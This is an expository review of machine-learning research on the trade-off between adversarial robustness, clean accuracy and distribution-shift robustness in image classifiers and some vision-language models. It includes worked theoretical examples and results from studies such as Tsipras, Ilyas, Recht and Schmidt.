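Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accurate) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%) and included three small MobileNets designed for phones. For each network, they took 1,000 random validation images, left out those it misclassified, and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose a random wrong class. The size of that change is the distortion, and a larger distortion means a more robust network. For pixel-wise changes, they used an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, which is close to PGD. For Euclidean changes, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that produces the target class. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

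Distortion fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the error. For pixel-wise changes, the fitted line was

distortion = 0.029 × ln(clean error) + 0.062

so halving the clean error lowers the distortion by about 0.02. The formula gives AlexNet a distortion of 0.038, or 9.6/255, and NASNet one of 0.011, or 2.8/255. Lines of the same form fitted the Euclidean distortions and CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the smallest harmful change that does not depend on any one attack.

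Su and colleagues fitted these lines to only six of the 18 networks, the ones on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network in the set was better on both accuracy and distortion. Any line through these networks must slope downwards, because a network that was both less accurate and less robust than another would not be on the frontier. The fit therefore describes how quickly the best available robustness fell as accuracy rose, but it is not evidence that accurate networks are less robust in general.

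The networks off the frontier don't follow the line. One MobileNet is about as accurate as AlexNet, at 59.1%, but was among the easiest networks to attack. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to pixel-wise changes and mostly more accurate. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture family matters more for robustness than network size.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, followed this up by drawing a curve for each architecture. The curve gives the lowest loss under attack that the architecture can reach at each level of ordinary loss. They trace it by minimising

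ξ × (loss under attack) + (1 − ξ) × (ordinary loss)

for values of ξ between 0 and 1. The curves differ between architectures. Standard training corresponds to ξ = 0, one end of the curve, so a comparison of standard networks says little about how robust each architecture could become.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), published two years before Su and colleagues' paper, Rozsa, Günther and Boult concluded that more accurate networks are harder to fool. They tested eight ImageNet networks, with clean accuracies from 56.8% for AlexNet to 74.9% for ResNet-152, and fooling the more accurate ones generally took larger changes to the image. For a photograph of a tiger shark, one of their attacks fooled VGG-16 by changing no pixel by more than 1/255, but needed changes of up to 5/255 for ResNet-50 and 9/255 for ResNet-152.

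Both studies included AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Their attacks also differed a great deal. Rozsa and colleagues used three methods that take little computation. Each computes a gradient and pushes the image in that one direction until the network's answer changes, which often doesn't find the smallest change that works. In Su and colleagues' tests, a single-step attack reached its target class in fewer than 3% of attempts, while the iterated version nearly always did. A network whose loss bends sharply around an image would look robust to a straight-line search but fragile to an iterated one.

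The two studies also used different images. Rozsa and colleagues used 10,000 training images that all eight networks classified correctly. A more accurate network may have fitted those images by a larger margin, so that larger changes were needed to fool it, without being more robust on new images. Su and colleagues used validation images and found the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 of their networks classified correctly.

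Finally, the attacks had different goals. Two of Rozsa and colleagues' methods succeed with any wrong class and the third aims at the most similar one, whereas Su and colleagues aimed at a random class. Su and colleagues suggest that an accurate network is more sensitive to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, so a small change is enough to make it mistake one breed for another. That can't fully explain their trend, because the trend also appeared when the target was the class the network rated least likely, and about 97% of those targets were unrelated to the true class.

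Su and colleagues' distortions are the more trustworthy of the two sets because they used iterated attacks. But because of how they selected models for the fit, neither study establishes a general relationship.

### What a ranking means when every network fails

The differences in distortion between these networks appear only at sizes of change where nearly all of them fail. Tsipras and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had almost no robust accuracy even at 2/255. The ImageNet distortions above suggest more robustness, but they measure the change needed to force one random class out of a thousand, and an attacker who will accept any mistake needs a smaller change. At the limits used on RobustBench, the robust accuracy of standard networks is close to zero, so there is almost no variation for clean accuracy to predict. Someone who expects such attacks gains very little by choosing AlexNet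 over NASNet, and loses 26 points of clean accuracy.

Standard networks do differ under a weaker threat model, in which the attacker can't see their weights and has to build the attack on another network. The danger then depends heavily on which network the attacker uses. Rozsa and colleagues found that 29% of the examples they made on VGG-16 with the fast gradient sign method also fooled VGG-19, while examples made on AlexNet almost never fooled another network. In tests by Su and colleagues, attacks built on VGG networks worked well against all the other models, whereas most attacks built on other networks worked only against models in the same family.

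### New test sets for old benchmarks

Results under distribution shift are much more regular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images for the new CIFAR-10 set from the collection that the original came from, and 10,000 for the new ImageNet set from the photo site Flickr, with crowd workers again checking that each ImageNet image showed its class. Every model was less accurate on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

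The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and the more accurate ones tended to lose less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method without a deep network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. In percentages, the models lay close to these lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Later models gained more accuracy on the new test set than on the old one. Many researchers had suspected that years of tuning on the same test images had produced models that fit those images and little else, which would have made the gains smaller on the new set.

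Recht and colleagues think the new images are a little harder. They measured how often crowd workers agreed that an image showed its class, and built three ImageNet test sets with different average rates of agreement. At 73% agreement, models scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original images. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which images to keep changed average accuracy by about 14 points. In all three, plotting models' new accuracy against their original accuracy gave close to a straight line.

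They also tested a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and it fell almost exactly on the line, so its resistance to attacks brought no more accuracy on the new images than the line predicts. Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, which, based on the line, would mean a drop of about 13 points on the new test set.

### Calculating effective robustness

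Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such lines to define effective robustness. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a line to standard models only and write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that it predicts at an original accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model f is

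ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images and 67.0% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new images, so ResNet-152's effective robustness is 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, because the margin of error on the new accuracy is about 0.9 points. The network's 11.3-point drop is therefore normal for a model of its accuracy.

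A straight line in percentages works badly for weak models. A method from before deep learning, based on "Fisher vectors", scored 35.1% and 24.1%. The line predicts 18.8%, which would credit an obsolete method with 5.3 points of effective robustness. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by first converting each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This "probit" scale stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. A line on that scale through just two of their models, AlexNet and the most accurate one, is

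Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.94 × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.305

It predicts 25.3% for the Fisher-vector method, slightly more than the actual score, and still predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152.

Even when the fit is good, a less accurate model can have higher effective robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that sometimes ignores the image and answers at random. If ResNet-152 did this half the time, it would score 39.2% on the original images and 33.6% on the new ones. The probit line predicts 28.7% on the new images, so its effective robustness would rise to almost five points while its accuracy on those images halved. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings, which is about −33 points in this example. They regard an intervention as useful only if both effective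 and relative robustness are positive.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 had a feature or training method meant to make them robust, but almost none of these interventions gave effective robustness on newly collected datasets. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but only a little. On the new ImageNet test set, networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line, and one trained on a private set of 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

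Resistance to attacks was a very poor predictor of robustness to these shifts. Its correlation with effective robustness on the new ImageNet images was −0.05. Adversarial training did help on a different test, which counts a model's worst answer across neighbouring frames of a video. On one such dataset, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But their relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the standard networks started with much higher accuracy and were still more accurate on the worst frames.

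### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to find out how general the pattern is. The models included logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods and modern networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a line on the probit scale explains.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
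| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new camera sites | 66 pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new camera sites | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

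On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the settings or adding images of the same kind moved a model along the same line.

A simple model suggests why. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with spread σ, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

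| Φ⁻¹(acc₂) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) | ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the random part of the shift barely affects the classifier. That leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. But an attacker chooses the direction after inspecting the classifier, so the bound no longer applies. This is a good explanation for why clean accuracy can predict performance on new photographs well but performance under attack badly.

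The line also fails for some shifts that don't involve an attacker. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. The simple model predicts this, because such noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

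### Where the correlation reverses

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where higher accuracy on the original data went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes over the data. Within almost every network, more passes raised accuracy on the original hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from each other, which covered a wider range of accuracies. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent.

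Their explanation is that some features help a model on the original data but mislead it on the shifted data. If cows usually stand on grass in the training images and on sand in the shifted ones, a model that relies more on the background will do better on the original data and worse on the shifted data.

Teney and colleagues also argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies chose models. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Many benchmarks make the problem worse by selecting models on their original accuracy, which excludes any that gave up some of it for better performance elsewhere. This criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who varied training time and still found models on one line throughout on CIFAR-10. Teney and colleagues admit that they can't estimate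 how common inverse patterns are. They also note that the best methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge of the task and beat all their models on both measures, so the trade-off they found there was avoidable.

Mislabelled training data can also make the correlation between original and shifted accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images from the source Miller and colleagues had used. They selected the training images so that the region predicted the label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that memorised every noisy label, those with higher original accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted images. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise.

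To memorise a wrong label, a network must use features unrelated to the task. These features do little harm on the original data, but a shift can change them all at once. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, more training data therefore raised accuracy on the original data and lowered accuracy on shifted data whenever some labels were wrong. Their satellite experiment is an extreme case, since few real datasets have both such noisy labels and such a strong misleading clue. It still gives developers a reason to check label quality before they trust accuracy on the original data as a guide to robustness.

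### Vision-language models and the choice of shifts

Tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also show that accuracy does not fully predict robustness. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight of them on three benchmarks. In pairs within one point of each other in accuracy, the model whose reasoning steps were better grounded in the visual input lost 4–7% less under distribution shift. Eight models are a small sample, but the result resembles the one from Camelyon17, where models with equal accuracy also behaved differently on new data.

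*OODBench* (2026) has an easier and a harder set of shifted images, with two possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, got 86.7% right on ordinary images, 74.9% on the easier shifted set and 58.9% on the harder one. Google's Gemini got 77.3% and 57.0% on the shifted sets, so each model leads on one of them. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on the harder set to 68.9% but lowered it on the easier one to 68.6%.

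A trade-off can appear when developers train such models to resist misleading clues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions where a familiar association points to the wrong answer. As the share of these questions in the training data rose, both models became more accurate on questions with new misleading clues and less accurate on ordinary questions. They may have learned to rely less on the usual clues even where those were right.

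Critics also doubt that the standard datasets contain large enough shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that older benchmarks covered only a narrow range of shifts. Mild shifts are the most likely to produce a straight line. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks are too easy for CLIP, possibly because its training data included similar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this kind of explanation by training CLIP models on only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. Their ability to generalise to the other kind fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore seems to come from training on the kinds of image in the shifted test sets, which are then hardly shifted from its training data.

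## Why would a robust model be less accurate?

Researchers have three main explanations for the loss of accuracy. First, some of the features that help a network classify clean images may be easy for an attacker to change, so a robust network cannot rely on them. Second, the classes may lie so close together that a small change can turn a typical member of one into a typical member of another. Third, the training set or the network may be too small to produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Enough data and a large enough network would eliminate a loss caused only by the third problem, but not one caused by either of the first two. Researchers have proved that each effect occurs in a simplified mathematical problem, but the proofs do not show that photographs have the same structure.

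### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The correct class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers, the weak features, each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so the sign of each matches y very slightly more often than not.

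Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which puts it three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that goes by the sign of this average therefore has a clean accuracy of

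Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature and move its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. This puts the average three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−3), about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't alter its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

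One might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each number by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

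The proof relies on the attack making the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. It has two cases, depending on whether the strong feature and the weak features point to the same class.

| What the classifier receives | On clean data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of feature point to the same class | Probability p; that class is correct | Probability 1 − p; the other class is correct |
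| They point to different classes | Probability 1 − p; the weak features are right | Probability p; the strong feature is right |

Within each row, clean and attacked inputs have the same distribution, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Their correct answers are opposite, so any answer that is right under attack would be wrong on clean data. Such answers are (1 − p)/p times as frequent under attack as on clean data in the first row, and p/(1 − p) times as frequent in the second. The second ratio is at least as large as the first because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, as the theorem states.

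The argument holds only if p is below 1. If the strong feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures. More generally, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 1 − p, so robustness need not reduce clean accuracy by more than the weak features add to the strong one. The attack must also be large enough. If the attacker could change each number by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be two standard deviations on the correct side. A classifier using that average would have a robust accuracy of 97.7%, better than one using the strong feature, so there would be no reason to give up the weak features.

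The theorem applies to every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed the training of one type of linear classifier when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d). Standard training produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and the resulting classifier has clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

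The same pattern appeared in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier used even pixels very weakly correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one ignored all pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training could also produce a robust classifier if the classifier received only the most informative pixels. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

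### Do photographs contain fragile but useful features?

The most influential evidence that they do comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change to each image:

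average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. In the worked example above, the strong feature scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second, while each weak feature scores 0.03 and −0.03.

To test whether such features exist in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features could predict the labels. They trained a standard network. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the image with it. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might have the label "frog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

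In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes in this version would call every dog a frog and get almost everything wrong. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
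|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs. This would also explain why an attack built on one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and those that learned the most from them were the easiest to fool with attacks built on the original network.

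In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They rebuilt each image from the features that an adversarially trained network uses, starting with an unrelated image and adjusting it until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. As a control, they did the same with a standard network. They then used standard training on each set of rebuilt images.

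| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (Euclidean limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images gave standard training some robustness, though far less than adversarial training gives.

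### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them independently reproduced the relabelling experiments and that no replication attempt failed. The disagreements were about what the results mean.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features, and tested this by training a linear classifier on only ten simple, provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features explain part of the random-target result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) With fixed targets, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The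 fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for fragile features, even though its accuracy is lower.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations are not needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, left them unaltered, and trained a new network on them with the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace concludes that a network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, and that in the relabelling experiment one network copies another through its errors.

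I think Wallace's result is compatible with the original claim, because a network can pass on useful knowledge through its errors only if it already has useful features.

 The original team gave much the same answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still answer correctly. These changes fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples, the new network scored 2.5% on the original test set, compared with 23.7% with PGD examples.

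Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass over 10,000 such images. Once it had fitted them almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 changed its answer on nearly every test image. Fragility can therefore come from overfitting, in which case a more robust model need not be less accurate. The original team accepted this and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features.

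In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the fragile features are useful in general. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a standard network's features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. They then divided each network's accuracy by what the same method achieves on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.31 for the fragile features and 0.79 for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts that work only for one style of training. Even so, if a shortcut raises an ordinary classifier's accuracy, removing it lowers that accuracy.

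They also retested the claim that rebuilt images make standard training robust, and the effect seems real but small. Under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was about 19%, close to the original 22%. Under a pixel-wise limit of 4/255, it was about 12%, and the methods that learn without labels gave almost no robustness.

### Would losing these features lower accuracy?

The relabelling experiments show that fragile features can predict the class, but Tsipras and colleagues' theorem also requires these features to add information that the robust ones don't provide. The experiments don't show this, because a feature can predict the class on its own and still add nothing to the others. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which standard training learns a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

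The rebuilt images don't settle the matter either, because the rebuilding itself probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. Standard training on the images from the robust network, which lost the fragile features, gave a clean accuracy about ten points below normal. The control images kept those features, and training on them still gave a clean accuracy almost eight points below normal.

There is some evidence about which features robust networks use less. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, compared standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that the robust ones respond to larger shapes and less to fine texture such as hair. The robust ResNet-50 was 4.3 points less accurate on ordinary images (71.5% against 75.8%), but more accurate on images with the texture replaced and the outlines intact (11.1% against 6.9%).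 If fine texture helps to separate similar classes and is also easy to alter, a robust network would lose accuracy in the way the theorem describes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate texture as the cause.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem in which the trade-off is gradual. Two classes form clouds of points with opposite means, and the clouds are wider in some directions than in others. The best classifier gives each direction a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training learns the correct means but behaves as if each variance s were larger:

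s′ = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

Here 1/λ is close to zero for a very weak attacker and grows with the attacker's strength. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is more informative, but the classes are only 0.2 apart along it. The most accurate classifier without an attack gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first. It is 98.7% accurate, but only 9% accurate if an attacker can move each point by 0.2. With 1/λ = 0.1, the classifier still uses the fragile second direction, but gives it almost the same weight as the first. Clean accuracy falls to 86%, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 79%.

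### Classes that lie too close together

Zhang and colleagues give an example with no fragile features. The input is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into strips of width ε, and the class alternates from one strip to the next. The attacker can move x by up to ε.

If ε = 0.1, there are ten strips. A point at 0.23 lies in the third strip and belongs to the negative class. Moving it by 0.1 puts it at 0.33, in the fourth strip, where the class is positive. An attacker can move any point into the opposite class this way, because each strip is exactly ε wide and the attacker can move a point by up to ε.

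| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct class for the strip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The most accurate classifier thus has no robustness, and the output of the most robust one doesn't depend on its input. More data can't change this, because the most accurate classifier already uses the correct rule.

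The example depends on the attacker being able to reach the next strip. With the same ten strips and a limit of 0.01, only points within 0.01 of one of the nine internal borders are at risk. These points make up 18% of the interval, so the perfectly accurate classifier has a robust accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for the constant guesser.

The large attack is arguably not a fair test. When x moves from 0.23 to 0.33, its correct class becomes positive, but robust error is still measured against the original class, so a classifier that labels the new input correctly is counted as wrong. Researchers try to choose limits small enough that the correct class of an image never changes, and this example violates that condition. It therefore shows that a badly chosen threat model can force a trade-off. Whether the usual limits are large enough to force one on real images depends on how far apart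 the classes are.

A milder form of the same objection applies to Tsipras and colleagues' problem. After the attack, a statistician who knew the distribution but didn't know about the attacker would assign nearly every input to the wrong class. The original answer remains reasonable because the attacker can't reverse the strong feature. In photographs, whatever people can see plays that role. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe the conflict as a mismatch between the differences that matter to people and those that are informative in the data.

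### Too little data

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to find with the available examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with opposite means and a standard deviation of at most a constant times the fourth root of d. One training example is enough for high clean accuracy. Against an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε, the number needed grows in proportion to ε²√d.

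To see where the difference comes from, suppose d = 10,000 and each number has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The simplest learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages them and uses the averages as weights. It classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum.

With one training example, the weights are very noisy. On a clean input, the noise mostly cancels over 10,000 terms. The weighted sum averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can match each change to the sign of the weight, so the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling. The weights average about 4.07 in absolute value, so an attack with a limit of ε = 0.5 can lower the sum by 0.5 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 20,000, which makes the classifier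 almost always wrong.

With ten training examples, the average size of a weight falls to about 1.5. The attack lowers the sum by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is about 99.6%. With unlimited data, this classifier is almost perfect on both accuracy and robustness, so this problem has no lasting trade-off.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. After n examples, a learner's best estimate of the class means is some pair m and −m, and given those examples, new inputs scatter equally around the two. With few noisy examples, m stays close to zero. If every entry of m is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract m from inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. Both classes then centre on zero, and no classifier can do better than random guessing. This happens when n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, which nearly matches the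 number of examples that suffices.

The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust classification. This may be why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the data they needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

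Their experiments on real images broadly agree with the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

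This explains why robustness is hard to achieve, but not directly why clean accuracy falls. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that if adversarial training discards fragile features, each image carries less usable information, so a network needs more images to reach the same accuracy.

### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found a more direct way that limited data can lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training in effect adds altered copies of the training examples. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum, in a setting where one set of weights has no error on clean or altered inputs. They proved that adding altered examples can increase clean error even if every added example has exactly the right output.

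A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output always equals a number a, and a second number b is irrelevant. In the original training examples, a and b both happen to be zero, so the examples give no information about how much weight either number should get. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples will set both weights to zero. If a and b vary independently around zero in the test data, with variances of 1 and 9, the learner's average squared error is 1.

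The learner now gets one correct example, with a = 1, b = 1 and output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are both 1/2. The predictions are now wrong by (b − a)/2, and the average squared error rises to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. The learner gives a too little weight and b a weight that should be zero, and the error on b matters more because b varies more. A second correct example with a different mix of a and b would determine both weights and bring the error to zero.

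In this account, the loss of accuracy comes from the way a learner fills gaps in its data, and it can occur without fragile features or overlapping classes. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a method called robust self-training avoids the loss in their setting. Their proofs cover linear regression without noise, so they don't show how much of a deep network's loss of accuracy has this cause.

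An explanation based on limited data also has to fit the earlier finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. If a shortage of data were the only cause, the loss of accuracy should eventually shrink as the dataset grew. Their experiments stopped at the full size of each dataset, so they don't rule out that the loss would shrink with more data.

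### Too small a network

A network may also lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. Research on this question, including a result by Bubeck and Sellke, concerns how smooth a network's output can be. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-class network gives an image a score of 1 and switches class at 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L to change its class. A guarantee against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 therefore requires an L below 2.

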